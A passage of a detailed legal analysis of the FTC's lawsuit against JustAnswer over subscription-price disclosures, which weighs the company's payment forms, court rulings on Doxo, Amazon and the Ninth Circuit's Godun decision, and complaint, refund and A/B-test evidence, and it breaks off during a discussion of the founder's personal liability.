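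## Whether the price was disclosed clearly enough

The March 2025 payment form stated the monthly fee, the renewal and the date of the first charge in one sentence above the "Confirm now" button. The FTC argues that disclosing these terms in small print was not enough, because Pearl had just told the same customers that they could join for $5. It does not allege that the disclosure was false.

Each count has its own legal test for that form, so JustAnswer could win on one and lose on another. As of 30 June 2026, no court had applied those tests in the FTC's case.

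Judges have recently ruled on subscription forms used by Amazon, Uber and the bill-payment company Doxo. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind federal judges in San Francisco, has also examined some of JustAnswer's sign-up pages.

### Small print and the $5 message

To prove deception under Section 5, the FTC has to show that the price claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers. It does not have to show that the claim misled everyone, so a seller cannot defend itself by pointing to satisfied customers.

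Small print is part of the net impression, so it can sometimes correct a claim that would mislead on its own. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Doxo, Inc* (2026), Judge Thomas Zilly of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington restated that a disclaimer does not remove a misleading impression if it is small or ambiguous, or if the rest of the advertisement contradicts it. The rule comes from *FTC v. Cyberspace.com*, a 2006 Ninth Circuit case about companies that mailed cheques to people. The companies disclosed in small print on the back that cashing a cheque would start a monthly internet subscription.

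The FTC says JustAnswer's sentence about the price was in small type and conflicted with Pearl's message. On a computer, the two statements appeared side by side, and the one that was easier to read gave a price that was about a ninth of the first day's charge.

JustAnswer's best defense is that the two statements are consistent, because the sentence above the button listed "the one-time join fee, and a $39 monthly membership fee today" as separate charges.

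The FTC's reading of Pearl's words is better, though. Pearl offered a form "to join JustAnswer for $5", which is different from saying that the join fee was $5, because nobody could join for $5 if joining also cost $39. The small print corrects that offer more than it adds detail to it, and a correction has to be more noticeable than an added detail.

That may still not be enough for the FTC to win without a trial, as the Doxo case shows. Doxo lets people pay bills to more than 115,000 companies through one website, although it has no relationship with most of them. The FTC sued it in April 2024, alleging among other things that it posed as those companies' official payment channel and concealed its delivery fees. In March 2025 the judge refused to dismiss any of the claims, citing the disclosures' light grey type and placement, according to GALA's *Do You Know Who You're Paying*.

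When the two sides later asked Judge Zilly to decide the case without a trial, he ruled for neither on deception. Doxo's page for LabCorp, a medical testing company, invited people in large letters to pay their LabCorp bill and stated in smaller, paler text that Doxo was not affiliated with LabCorp. The judge thought the large text could mislead people and that the disclaimers were less prominent. But a marketing professor testified for Doxo that reasonable customers would understand the page, so the judge left the question for trial. He also left the question of delivery fees for trial, because the phrases "Pay Bill" and "Amount to Pay" did not clearly rule out an extra charge.

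Pearl's message is less ambiguous than "Pay Bill" because it included a price for joining. JustAnswer could still hire similar experts, and a judge might then want a trial before deciding how customers would read the word "join". For now, the company needs a ruling that its message could not have misled any reasonable customer, like the ruling Uber got on its "$0 delivery fee" claim.

Doxo had fared better in a 2022 lawsuit brought by CMRE Financial Services, in which a court in the same federal district found that Doxo's disclaimers were no smaller than the other text on the page. Doxo relied on that decision against the FTC, but Judge Zilly distinguished it, partly because the earlier court had not discussed the disclaimers' paler colour. The 2022 decision would help JustAnswer only if JustAnswer's small print were about as large as the surrounding text, and the screenshots show that it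 was smaller.

Even if the FTC proves that the March 2025 form was misleading, the finding might not cover the whole period since January 2022. Doxo's lawyers called this the "DirecTV Problem", after a 2018 case in which the FTC's theory covered more than 40,000 advertisements published over eight years. In a case against a defendant named Johnson, a judge refused to draw conclusions about every website from examples the FTC had picked. But in Doxo's case, Judge Zilly accepted an FTC investigator's screenshots from December 2023 as representative, because Doxo had not shown that other versions from the relevant period differed in ways that mattered.

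JustAnswer can make a stronger version of this objection, because its forms differed in ways that matter. Some of those used between about late 2022 and mid-2024 showed both fees above the card fields, so a judge could reasonably find that the 2025 form was deceptive but an earlier one was not.

### Whether customers would notice and understand the fee

ROSCA requires clear and conspicuous disclosure but does not define the phrase. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2025), Judge John Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington borrowed a definition from cases on other consumer laws. Under that definition, a disclosure is clear if it is reasonably understandable and conspicuous if customers will readily notice it. He judged both from a reasonable consumer's point of view and in the full context of the transaction.

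JustAnswer has a good argument that its wording was clear, since the sentence in the March 2025 form used plain words. The sentence's main defect is that it omitted the amount of the join fee. The FTC objects that Pearl's message made the sentence confusing. This objection is more persuasive as an explanation of why people overlooked the monthly fee than as a criticism of the wording.

Doxo told customers that subscribers to its doxoPLUS service paid all their bills without delivery fees, but only about 86% of subscribers' payments were free of them. Judge Zilly held that this disclosure was unclear because it was untrue. That part of his ruling does not help the FTC against JustAnswer, because JustAnswer's small print matched what the FTC says it charged.

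The FTC has a stronger argument that the fee was not conspicuous. Judge Zilly also found that Doxo had failed to disclose its subscription price of $5.99 a month conspicuously, because it was in the middle of a short paragraph, in the same type as the words around it. He decided this from a screenshot and did not leave it for trial.

JustAnswer's form was better than Doxo's in one respect and worse in others. JustAnswer put the monthly fee in bold, while Doxo did not emphasise its price. But Doxo's price appeared under a heading that named the subscription, beside a box that customers had to tick to subscribe, so even someone who skimmed the page had two signs that Doxo was selling a subscription. JustAnswer's heading was about asking a vet, and the monthly fee came after the terms of service, the privacy policy and the join fee in one long sentence.

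The position of the sentence favours JustAnswer, because courts generally expect people to look directly above or below a button before pressing it. The FTC objects to the size of the text but does not allege that the company used pale lettering. A judge could decide that bold figures beside a payment button gave enough notice to someone about to spend money.

Judge Chun handled similar arguments more cautiously than Judge Zilly. The FTC had sued Amazon over how it enrolled shoppers in Prime, its subscription for faster delivery and other benefits. Amazon offered Prime while people were buying something else. One checkout page called Prime "FREE" four times and promised "no commitments". Judge Chun thought a jury could find that these claims obscured the price. He thought it could also find for Amazon, which had expert evidence that shoppers were familiar with such pages and would notice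 the terms.

Neither ruling binds the judge in the JustAnswer case. Together, they suggest that a court could rule against the 2025 form based on its appearance alone but might prefer to hear evidence first. They offer little support for JustAnswer's request to end the case now. Judge Chun had also rejected Amazon's motion to dismiss in 2024. Courthouse News' *Amazon must face FTC lawsuit over hard-to-cancel Prime membership* reported that he declined to rule, as a matter of law, that the enrolment process could not deceive reasonable consumers.

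The Doxo case settled before a trial on the deception claims, so the Ninth Circuit is unlikely to review Judge Zilly's ruling on conspicuousness. He had ordered the two sides to try mediation by the end of June 2026. In August, Doxo agreed to pay $2.1 million without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The FTC's commissioners approved the settlement 2-0, according to the trade publication Payments Dive.

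### Whether the terms came before the card details

Even a clear disclosure can violate ROSCA if it comes too late. The law requires sellers to disclose the terms "before obtaining the consumer's billing information", and courts have recently interpreted this requirement strictly.

Amazon's shoppers chose how to pay on one page and saw the terms of Prime on the next. Amazon argued that this was lawful because it gave the terms when it obtained permission to use the card for Prime. Judge Chun disagreed because Congress had referred to obtaining billing information, not permission to use it, and Amazon already had that information by the time it showed the terms. He ruled for the FTC on this point in September 2025, concluding that no reasonable jury could find otherwise.

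Doxo lost for the same reason. Customers entered a card to pay a bill and saw the subscription price only on the next page. Doxo pointed out that they could switch to another card then. Judge Zilly said this did not matter, because the company already had details that would give it access to the customer's account. He cited the Uber ruling of April 2026, which had rejected a similar argument. Uber displayed its subscription terms on the same screen as a payment method it already had on file.

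JustAnswer's form differs from all three because new customers had no card on file and entered their card details on the same form that showed the monthly fee. The dispute is therefore about whether the company obtained the card number when the customer typed it in above the fee or when the customer clicked below the fee.

The FTC can point out that early disclosure is meant to let people consider the price before they commit. Someone who has just entered a card number is more likely to carry on.

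JustAnswer has the stronger argument on the statutory text, because typing a card number into a web page does not necessarily give it to the company. The answer could depend on when the page sent the card details to JustAnswer's servers. If it sent them as customers typed, the company obtained them before the click. If it sent them only after the click, the Amazon and Doxo rulings would not settle the question.

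Amazon settled soon after the judge found that it had taken billing information too early, a finding recorded in a copy of the settlement order in Open Class Actions' *Amazon FTC Settlement Information*. A jury trial on the remaining claims began on 22 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), and the parties reached an agreement that month. Keller and Heckman's *Amazon to Pay Record $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims* reports that Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion for customers. The jury never decided whether the terms were conspicuous or whether shoppers had consented.

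### Whether pressing "Confirm now" was consent

Judge Chun asked whether a reasonable consumer would know that pressing the button on Amazon's enrolment pages meant agreeing to join Prime on its terms. Under the same test, a JustAnswer customer must do something that signals agreement and know what they are agreeing to buy.

JustAnswer can show fairly easily that customers signalled agreement, because its disclosure named the button they pressed. This was more direct than one of Amazon's Prime enrolment buttons, which read "Get FREE Same-Day Delivery" and enrolled shoppers even if they never completed their purchase.

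JustAnswer has a harder time than Amazon showing that customers knew the terms. Amazon's page had a link for people who did not want Prime, and the company had evidence that shoppers who saw a "No Thanks" link would understand that the brighter button started a subscription. JustAnswer's form had no similar option because the company did not sell single answers without a subscription.

Doxo had stronger evidence than JustAnswer does that its customers agreed to a subscription. They ticked a separate box to start it and could pay their bills without subscribing. Judge Zilly called that click "irrelevant" because Doxo had not disclosed the important terms properly, so customers could not have given informed consent to them. Judge Chun treated poor disclosure only as possible evidence that consent was missing, and he left the matter to the jury.

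If the court follows Judge Zilly, the consent count will largely depend on the disclosure count. If the court finds that the terms were clear and conspicuous, the FTC would have difficulty showing that a customer who pressed the button directly below them had not agreed to them.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling on JustAnswer's own pages

JustAnswer has already lost a dispute over what people agree to when they sign up. In a proposed class action that began in 2022, customers said they had paid $1 to $5 for an answer and that the company had then enrolled them in subscriptions costing $46 to $60 a month. JustAnswer wanted the claims sent to arbitration, a private alternative to court, as its terms of service required. In *Quamina v. JustAnswer LLC* (2024), Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to send five of the customers to arbitration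 but sent a sixth, Renee Pettit, who did not appeal.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal on 15 April 2025. Judge Ryan Nelson (2025), in *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC*, explained that the company had to show that customers had agreed to the terms under California contract law. When a website does not make people tick a box or press a button marked "I agree", the company must prove that it gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and that the customer did something that unambiguously showed agreement. To meet the second requirement, the page must say explicitly which action counts as agreement.

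The customers had signed up at different times and seen different payment pages. The table below shows why each page failed and includes the March 2025 form from the FTC's complaint for comparison.

| Payment page | Notice of the terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasha Davis | Small grey text on a grey background, away from the "Start my trial" button | Not conspicuous |
| Kristie Nelson | Small text in the normal colour, away from the button | Not conspicuous |
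| Kseniya Godun, Latoya Foust and Moya McDowell | "I agree" beside a box that JustAnswer had already ticked, with a "Connect now" button | No unambiguous agreement; the court did not decide whether the notice was conspicuous |
| March 2025 form | Small text directly above the button, beginning "By clicking 'Confirm now' I agree" | Not before the court |

The page that Godun, Foust and McDowell saw had the same pre-checked box and button as the June 2022 form in the FTC's complaint. The court found the page inadequate because its text did not state that pressing "Connect now" meant accepting the terms. JustAnswer had also sent some customers emails that listed a $5 join fee and a $46 membership fee that would renew automatically. The court gave these emails no weight, partly because they arrived after the transaction.

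The March 2025 form would probably pass the second step. Its wording closely resembles "By tapping 'Play' I agree to the Terms of Service", which Nelson gives as an example of explicit notice. JustAnswer may have changed its forms because Judge Donato criticised the missing phrase in 2024, although the screenshots do not show why it changed them.

The ruling does not decide the FTC's case. It was about whether customers had noticed and accepted a link to a long document containing an arbitration clause, while the FTC's case is about a price that JustAnswer printed on the form itself. Customers could read "$39" without opening any link, so a form could show them what they would pay even if it failed to bind them to arbitration.

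The legal standards also differ, in the FTC's favour. Contract law can hold people to terms they did not read but should have noticed, but ROSCA requires express and informed consent, so a company could create a valid contract and still break ROSCA. The burden of proof, however, is now on the FTC, which has to show that JustAnswer broke the law, whereas JustAnswer had to prove that its customers had agreed to arbitrate.

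The decision is still useful to the FTC because judges assess the visibility of online terms in much the same way in both kinds of case, looking at type size, colour, position and everything else on the screen. Judge Zilly quoted an earlier Ninth Circuit contract case when he found that Doxo's price was not conspicuous. The Godun decision also fits the FTC's theory because it requires that, when a one-time purchase starts a renewing membership, it must be clear that the customer is agreeing to the later payments as well as the first.

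The initials in the FTC's case number indicate that the lawsuit is before Judge Donato, who would therefore apply the decision. He has already examined JustAnswer's payment pages and found the notice on several of them inadequate, and an appeals court upheld that result. He could still find that a price in bold type is easier to notice than an underlined link.

The same decision gives some support to JustAnswer's argument that the FTC should not turn its layout preferences into legal rules. The court said that it had not created a checklist for website designers and that even minor design differences could change the result.

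In a separate opinion that the other two judges did not join, Nelson went further in the company's favour. He would have held that the notice on the Godun, Foust and McDowell pages was conspicuous enough, since any reasonably careful user would recognise the underlined words as a link. He also thought the Ninth Circuit was wrong to require sites to spell out which action counts as agreement, because traditional contract law allows courts to infer agreement from conduct. His discussion of conspicuousness concerned a link to the terms, not a price.

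Other companies have succeeded in court with clearer forms. In *Ortiz v. University Credit Union*, the Ninth Circuit distinguished the JustAnswer decision and held a customer to an arbitration agreement. The credit union's form was closer to a "clickwrap", in which the user ticks a box or presses a button to accept the terms. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026) gave a partial victory to SimpliSafe, a home alarm company, after applying the same test to the pages where customers bought equipment and enrolled in a trial of its monitoring service. Both cases were about arbitration, so they show how a seller can obtain agreement to its terms but not how prominently it must state a price.

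JustAnswer once came close to using a clickwrap. The Godun opinion noted that the result might have been different if the company had asked customers to tick the box themselves. An empty box beside the monthly fee would also have given JustAnswer better evidence of consent under ROSCA, if the fee was easy to see.

In the legal blog post *Another TOS Formation Failure in the 9th Circuit*, Goldman observes that California's state courts had already rejected JustAnswer's way of getting customers to accept its terms. In that earlier case, *Sellers v. JustAnswer LLC* (2021), the notice was in smaller print than anything else on the page and in a grey that was hard to read against a dark background. By 2025 the company had moved the notice next to the button and referred to the button by name, but the type was still small.

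### The pending class action

Another group of customers may get a ruling on the disclosures themselves. Linda Larson, a Texas resident, filed a proposed class action against the company in federal court in Los Angeles on 23 October 2025, less than three months before the FTC sued. Her complaint, *Larson v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025), relies on a federal law about electronic payments and on Texas and California consumer laws. It does not include a ROSCA claim because only the FTC and the states can enforce ROSCA.

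Larson says she contacted JustAnswer in February 2022 about charges connected with her son's Microsoft video game. The company then began charging her about $46 a month. The payments appeared on her statements under the name "Tech Geek", so she at first thought they came from a different technology service. According to her complaint, they continued until spring 2025, by which time she had paid more than $1,000.

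JustAnswer's best evidence is a line near the top of some of its forms that gave both the join fee and the monthly fee. Larson alleges that when customers moved the mouse on the payment page, a pop-up window covered part of this line, hiding the monthly fee and leaving only the words "Unlimited conversations—one-time $5 join fee and". Her lawyers make the allegation "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but do not claim direct knowledge. If they can prove it, a judge could not assume that customers saw the whole line just because it was on the page.

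California's Automatic Renewal Law, one of the statutes she uses, defines "clear and conspicuous" more precisely than ROSCA does. A seller can comply by putting the renewal terms in larger type than the surrounding text, or by setting them apart with a contrasting font, colour or symbols. JustAnswer could argue that the bold fee on its 2025 form meets this definition. But the definition also applies to the cancellation policy and the fact that the subscription continues until the customer cancels, so emphasising only the price might not be enough.

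Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, listed *Larson et al. v. JustAnswer LLC* as pending in 2026.

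## Whether customers were misled, and how many

Besides the payment pages, the FTC has evidence of how customers reacted to them. Nearly all of it comes from JustAnswer's files: complaints logged by its agents, a presentation on refunds and card disputes, and research into what people understood about the price. JustAnswer kept these records to run its business, so none of them directly measures how many people it misled.

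The main figures in the FTC's complaint are as follows.

| Evidence | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints tagged "unaware of recurring membership" | 1 February 2020 to 19 July 2024 | 679,035 |
| Customer service contacts about "payment confusion" | Late 2022 | About 25% of all contacts |
| Customers who disputed a charge with their card company | 2022 | About 238,000, more than 8% of active users |
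| Customers who told their card company the charge was fraudulent | 2022 | More than 115,000 |
| Refunds for "payment confusion" | 2022 | $7.9 million to more than 90,000 customers |
| Refund requests for "payment confusion" that agents declined | 2022 | 50% |
| Would-be chargebacks that JustAnswer refunded automatically | 2022 | 76% |

JustAnswer does not appear to have responded publicly to these figures as of early December 2026. In a statement to AARP, its lawyer defended its prices, disclosures and cancellation options but did not mention complaints or refunds. MLex's summary of the motion to dismiss does not mention them either. The company cannot dispute the FTC's facts in such a motion, so the omission is not an admission.

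### Complaints to the company

When a customer complains, a JustAnswer agent tags the complaint in the company's customer database with the reason. The company defines the tag "unaware of recurring membership" as covering customers who did not know about the ongoing charges, thought they were paying once for one question, or said they knew nothing of any membership. According to the FTC, JustAnswer received an average of 12,500 such complaints a month.

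The tag records what customers said, and agents did not necessarily check whether it was true. Most customers have little reason to lie, but one who forgot to cancel might find it easier to say they never knew about the subscription. Some customers may not have known about a membership because a relative had used their card.

The total also counts complaints rather than people. The FTC says 12,500 consumers complained each month, as if each complaint came from a different person, but some customers complained more than once. One customer who wrote in August 2023 got a refund only after asking repeatedly. The FTC does not say whether agents tagged each of that customer's messages separately.

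In other ways, the figure is too low. It leaves out complaints that agents tagged only as "unsure about the costs of membership". Under the company's guidance, that tag covers customers such as one asking why they had paid $5 for a vet's answer and then been charged another $35. These complaints match Count I, the claim that JustAnswer misrepresented the cost of joining, better than many in the headline total. The figure also leaves out people who went straight to their bank, posted a bad review or never noticed the charges.

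A bigger difficulty for the FTC is that the complaint count starts 23 months before 1 January 2022, when the alleged violations began. If complaints arrived at a steady rate, about 291,000 came before that date and about 388,000 came afterwards. The FTC gives no yearly totals, so the true split could be quite different.

The count also stops on 19 July 2024, around the time JustAnswer, according to the FTC, finished removing the monthly fee from the top of most payment forms. It therefore includes few, if any, complaints about the March 2025 form, which the FTC criticises in most detail. The FTC would need later figures to show that many customers misunderstood that form.

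The late 2022 figure of 25% comes from JustAnswer's customer service supervisors. The supervisors counted a customer as confused about payment if the customer thought they were paying for only one question or paying only $1, or did not realise they had joined a membership. The figure is a share of the people who contacted customer service, most of whom presumably had some problem, so it does not mean that a quarter of all customers were confused. It does show that price was a major reason people contacted the company.

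The FTC quotes four complaints at length, all from the summer of 2023. In July, an older customer on a fixed income said that "the way I read it was it was a one-time $5 fee", with a membership only for people who wanted to use the service again. This customer had apparently seen a mention of membership and thought it was optional. The complaint is more useful to the FTC than one from somebody who read nothing, because it suggests that the offer to join for $5 affected how the customer understood the rest of the page.

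Another customer, who wanted $65 back, wrote in June 2023, "After I put in my CC info is when I got the total." If that is accurate, it supports the FTC's claim that the terms came too late. The August customer said they had agreed only to $5 and had asked for a refund minutes after paying. Someone who objects that quickly is unlikely to have forgotten about a subscription.

But the FTC's lawyers chose these four from hundreds of thousands. The four show how a customer could be misled, but we can't use them to estimate how often it happened.

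### Refunds and card disputes

The refund and dispute figures come from a presentation that JustAnswer employees prepared in 2023 using 2022 data. They are easier to interpret than the complaint total because they fall entirely within the period of the alleged violations and because the presentation gives disputes as a share of active users.

JustAnswer's staff recorded why customers asked for refunds. The most common reason was "Payment Confusion", which covered people who had not realised they were signing up for a monthly membership and people who thought the cost was only $1 or $5.

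The average refund in this category was just under $88. The two payment forms from 2022 in the FTC's complaint show monthly fees of $37 and $50, so $88 would cover about two months at those prices. This suggests many people had paid at least one renewal before getting a refund. The average could also be high because some customers paid much larger monthly fees or a few had been paying for a long time.

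According to the presentation, agents declined half of the requests for such refunds, which is less severe than the FTC's allegation that JustAnswer generally refused them unless customers made threats. Both could be true if most of the customers who got refunds had made threats, but the FTC does not say how many did.

Card disputes are harder to interpret than refund requests because the presentation, as the FTC describes it, does not show how many were about the subscription. Some of the 238,000 customers may have been unhappy with an answer or failed to get a refund after cancelling. Others may have known about the fee and thought calling the bank was the easiest way to get it back.

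Nearly half of them called the charge fraudulent. Cardholders usually report fraud when they believe they did not authorise a payment. One would expect this from people who thought they had agreed to pay $5, and also from people who did not recognise the name on their statement, as Linda Larson says happened to her. A few customers may have been victims of card theft.

Debi Staron, the 67-year-old customer AARP interviewed, also got her money back through her card company. She was helping a friend sell things on Facebook and wanted to know how to set up the payment app Zelle. She thought an answer was worth $5 and missed the subscription. "I should have known better," she said. AARP describes the $65 fee as annual, but JustAnswer charged it monthly.

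She was a typical JustAnswer customer, tired and in a hurry to solve a problem, so the FTC can argue that the company should have designed its form for people like her. But JustAnswer can point out that she blamed herself for not reading it.

### How automatic refunds reduced chargebacks

A company with this many disputes would normally risk enforcement action from Visa and Mastercard. When a customer disputes a payment and the bank reverses it, the reversal counts against the seller as a chargeback. The card networks put sellers with too many chargebacks into enforcement programmes, where they face extra monitoring and sometimes fines or the loss of the account they need to take card payments.

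JustAnswer dealt with this partly by contesting disputes, and the FTC says it paid millions of dollars for services that helped it to do so. It also used rapid dispute resolution, a service that works as follows:

1. The customer contacts the card company to dispute a charge.
2. The service automatically refunds the customer on the seller's behalf.
3. The dispute ends there, so it never becomes a chargeback.

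In 2022, JustAnswer used the service to refund 76 of every 100 disputes that would otherwise have become chargebacks, so only the other 24 could count towards its chargeback rate. In its presentation, the company credited the service with keeping it out of the networks' enforcement programmes.

JustAnswer could not credibly use a low chargeback rate as evidence that its customers were content, because it had paid to settle most of the disputes before they were counted. Using the service to do this was not improper, and it returned money to customers who might otherwise have waited weeks. The refunds are not an admission that those customers were right, because the process is automatic and nobody investigates who is at fault.

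Customers who told JustAnswer that they had misunderstood the price had an even chance of a refund, while most of those whose bank disputes were about to become chargebacks got one automatically. This may partly explain why, according to the FTC, many people disputed charges without first complaining to the company. The complaint and dispute figures therefore cover partly different groups of customers, and neither includes everyone who objected.

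### The test of "plus a monthly plan"

JustAnswer frequently runs A/B tests, in which it shows different visitors different versions of a page and compares how many sign up. Most have nothing to do with the price. In one, the company compared the heading "Get your answer in minutes" with "Fix your laptop's power issue now".

In 2021 JustAnswer tested two versions of Pearl's last message before the payment form. One offered visitors a page "to join JustAnswer for only $1 plus a monthly plan", and the other left out "plus a monthly plan". Significantly fewer people signed up after seeing the longer message, and the FTC says JustAnswer chose the shorter one for that reason.

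This test is better evidence of cause and effect than the complaints. If JustAnswer assigned visitors to the two messages at random, as companies normally do in such tests, the four extra words caused the fall in sign-ups. The FTC does not say how large the fall was or how many people took part. "Significantly" could mean that the difference was large, or only that it was too large to attribute to chance.

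The result is good evidence that the subscription was material to customers' decisions, which the FTC has to prove for its deception count. Some people changed their minds when they learned there was a monthly plan, even though the message did not give the price. JustAnswer would find it hard to argue that customers did not care about the subscription after its own test showed otherwise.

The test is weaker evidence that customers were deceived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people signed up after the shorter message and 80 after the longer one. The difference suggests, but does not prove, that 20 people joined without knowing about the subscription. If everyone who saw the shorter message had then read the monthly fee on the payment form, both groups would have known about the subscription before they paid, and similar numbers would probably have joined.

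However, people can react differently to the same fact depending on when they learn it. A visitor who hears about "a monthly plan" with no price might assume it is expensive and leave, but the same visitor might accept a $37 fee on seeing it in the form. Another might accept the fee reluctantly because they have already described their problem and do not want to start again elsewhere. Neither would have been deceived about the fee, but both would widen the gap between the two groups.

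JustAnswer's researchers also interviewed people individually about the two versions that year, and their findings help to choose between these explanations. When the message mentioned the monthly plan, a majority "recognized it involved immediate membership sign-up". When it didn't, people were less likely to understand that they would join and pay for a membership all at once. The researchers suggested that the company clarify the phrase "$1 join fee" and make sure people understood that the first charges would be made at the same time.

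The A/B test measured only people's actions. In the interviews, the researchers asked people what they understood, which is directly relevant to what the FTC has to prove. Their answers make it more likely that some of the extra sign-ups came from misunderstanding. Part of the confusion was about whether the subscription fee would be charged immediately, which matches the FTC's complaint about timing.

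The FTC does not say how many people the researchers interviewed or what proportion misunderstood the shorter message. "Less understood" would be true whether understanding fell from 90% to 80% or from 60% to 10%. Only a majority understood even the longer message.

Interviewees may also read the page more carefully than a customer with a sick dog would, because they know someone will ask them about it. If so, real customers understood less than the interviews suggest.

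Both studies took place before the period covered by the FTC's allegations. They remain relevant because, according to the agency, Pearl's offer stayed much the same afterwards. But JustAnswer later changed the payment form, and a finding about how people understood the message in 2021 cannot show how many misunderstandings a later form corrected.

### What former customers thought

In late 2022 and early 2023, JustAnswer surveyed past customers about how familiar they were with the company. Among those who remembered using it, almost two-thirds responded negatively. In its summary, the company wrote that their responses centred on "price transparency and amount, and answer quality".

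The summary combines people who found the price unclear with people who found it too high or disliked the answer they got, so it does not show that two-thirds of customers said they were misled. The FTC does not say how many people responded. The result also excludes those who had forgotten the company, and customers are more likely to remember an unexpected $50 charge than a routine chat about a dishwasher.

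The individual comments are more informative than the proportion. One person called JustAnswer a "decent source" but said it was not clear that paying for a specific answer also meant a recurring monthly charge. That customer seems to have been satisfied with the advice, so the objection was not simply general disappointment. Another complained of "very tricky ads" that led to a large charge "unless you read the small print". The FTC can cite this as evidence that the ads were misleading, but JustAnswer can point out that the customer acknowledged the price was in the small print.

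In September 2022 the company also analysed how customers who had cancelled described their experience. Its staff concluded that payment issues were the biggest cause of dissatisfaction among those who had cancelled recently. The main issues were unclear fees, the charge that followed the initial $1, and customer service agents' inability to help with chargebacks.

Customers who cancel are likely to be less satisfied than those who stay, but the difference is probably smaller at JustAnswer than at most subscription companies, because a satisfied customer with only one question would have good reason to cancel soon after asking it. The analysis identifies the most common grievance among customers who cancelled, but the FTC does not say how many of them had a grievance.

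### Why complaints continued when the price was clearer

The FTC says complaints came in "consistently high numbers" even when JustAnswer stated the fee more prominently. The four complaints it quotes from summer 2023 were made when some forms stated both fees in a line above the card fields.

The FTC concludes that even the clearer forms were not clear enough, because Pearl had already told customers that they could join for $1 or $5. In its view, people who thought they knew the price had no reason to look for another. The 2021 interviews support this explanation, because adding a few words to Pearl's message improved understanding. Another possible reason is the pop-up window that, according to Larson, hid the monthly fee on some of these forms.

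JustAnswer could draw the opposite conclusion. If complaints stayed the same whether or not the price was prominent, its prominence may have had little to do with them. Any company that charges millions of people every month will get complaints from some who did not read the form, forgot what it said or regretted the purchase.

The FTC says that JustAnswer made the purchase flow more deceptive in about mid-2024 by removing the line above the card fields. If that line made no difference to complaints while it was there, it is harder to argue that removing it misled more people. The FTC could reply that the line helped some customers, but too few to solve the problem.

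The FTC's wording does not settle the matter because it refers to the number of complaints, not the rate. If JustAnswer gained customers after introducing the clearer form, the same number of complaints would mean a smaller share of people were confused. Any improvement would also have taken time to show up, because someone who joined through an old form in mid-2022 and first noticed the charges a year later would have complained while the new form was in use.

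The court would need the number of complaints per 1,000 sign-ups for each version of the form, based on the version each customer saw, to choose between the two readings. If that rate fell from late 2022 and rose from mid-2024, it would show that the line had helped and removing it did harm. If the rate stayed flat, it would mean that the line had made little difference, but it could not show whether Pearl's message was to blame.

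The 2021 test might answer that last question. JustAnswer knows, or once knew, which customers saw "plus a monthly plan" before joining. If they later complained and disputed charges much less often than customers who saw the shorter message, the shorter message probably misled people. If the two groups complained equally often, the company would have a good argument that something else caused the complaints. The FTC does not say whether anyone made this comparison.

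### How many people

The FTC alleges that JustAnswer misled "hundreds of thousands" of customers. The number of customer complaints makes this plausible. If they arrived at a steady rate, there would have been about 388,000 tagged complaints between January 2022 and July 2024. Nearly half of those would have to be repeats, mistakes or false excuses for the complaints to represent fewer than 200,000 misled customers. The estimate leaves out customers who were misled but did not complain to the company, and those who joined after July 2024 and complained later.

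The refund figures for 2022 point to a similar scale. If the 90,000 people who got refunds for payment confusion represent the half of requests that agents approved, about 180,000 people asked for one. The average of 12,500 tagged complaints a month would give 150,000 over a year. Both estimates are rough and draw on overlapping records, but their similarity lends them some support.

JustAnswer had somewhat under three million active users in 2022. About 8% of them asked for a refund because of payment confusion or disputed a charge if everyone who asked for such a refund also disputed a charge, and about 14% if nobody did both. Some of the disputes had nothing to do with the price, so the share of users who objected because they had misunderstood the price could be below 8%.

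JustAnswer can therefore say that at least 86% of its active users did neither. This would not be a complete defence, and it does not show that all of those users were well informed. Some probably noticed the charge, cancelled and decided that $40 was not worth disputing. Others may not have noticed it at all.

The most obvious missing number is how many people signed up. Without it, nobody can tell whether the 679,035 complaints came from 5% of new customers or 25%. The company says it has helped over 10 million people, but that figure can't be used instead because it covers an unspecified period and may include people who never subscribed.

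JustAnswer must have the number, and the FTC could obtain it in the exchange of evidence if the case survives the motions to dismiss. The FTC's lawsuit against the bill-payment company Doxo had reached that stage, and the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2026) gave totals as well as complaints. About 500 of some 100,000 billers (the businesses whose bills people paid through Doxo), or 0.5 per cent, had complained to Doxo, so the judge could see how common the problem was among billers.

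Records of how people used JustAnswer would also help. Most customers ask one question, either because they thought they had bought one answer or because they had only one problem. The number who paid for a second and third month without ever returning to the site would be more revealing. Some people knowingly keep subscriptions they do not use, but if most one-question customers kept paying until they saw a bank statement and then cancelled immediately, it would be hard to believe they had known about the fee from the start.

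Neither side has yet produced the kind of survey that courts often see in advertising cases. The FTC's complaint cites none, although the agency did not need one to file the case. In such a survey, researchers would show one group of potential JustAnswer customers the actual purchase flow and another group a version in which Pearl stated both fees, then ask each group what they would be charged that day and the following month. The difference between the groups' answers would show how many people the original wording misled, without relying on who chose to complain. Researchers would have to repeat the test for each main version of the payment form to cover the whole period since January 2022.

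## What Kurtzig knew, and what he and the company could owe

A company can break Section 5 or ROSCA without meaning to, so the FTC can win all three counts against JustAnswer without proving what anyone there knew. Knowledge matters when the court decides whether Kurtzig has to pay refunds himself and whether either defendant also has to pay a civil penalty. The court applies a different test to each decision.

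### When an executive is personally liable

To hold an executive liable, the FTC must show that the company broke the law and that the executive either took part in the practice directly or had authority to control it. The court can then order the executive not to repeat the conduct, even if the executive didn't know that customers were being misled.

To make an executive pay refunds, the FTC also has to prove that the executive knew the claims were misleading, did not care whether they were true, or strongly suspected deception and avoided finding out. It does not have to prove that the executive intended to cheat anyone.

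Kurtzig would find it hard to deny authority over the website. He founded the company and runs it, and the FTC alleges that he approved or rejected proposed changes to the site, including all text about the service's price. If he did, he also took part in making the price claims.

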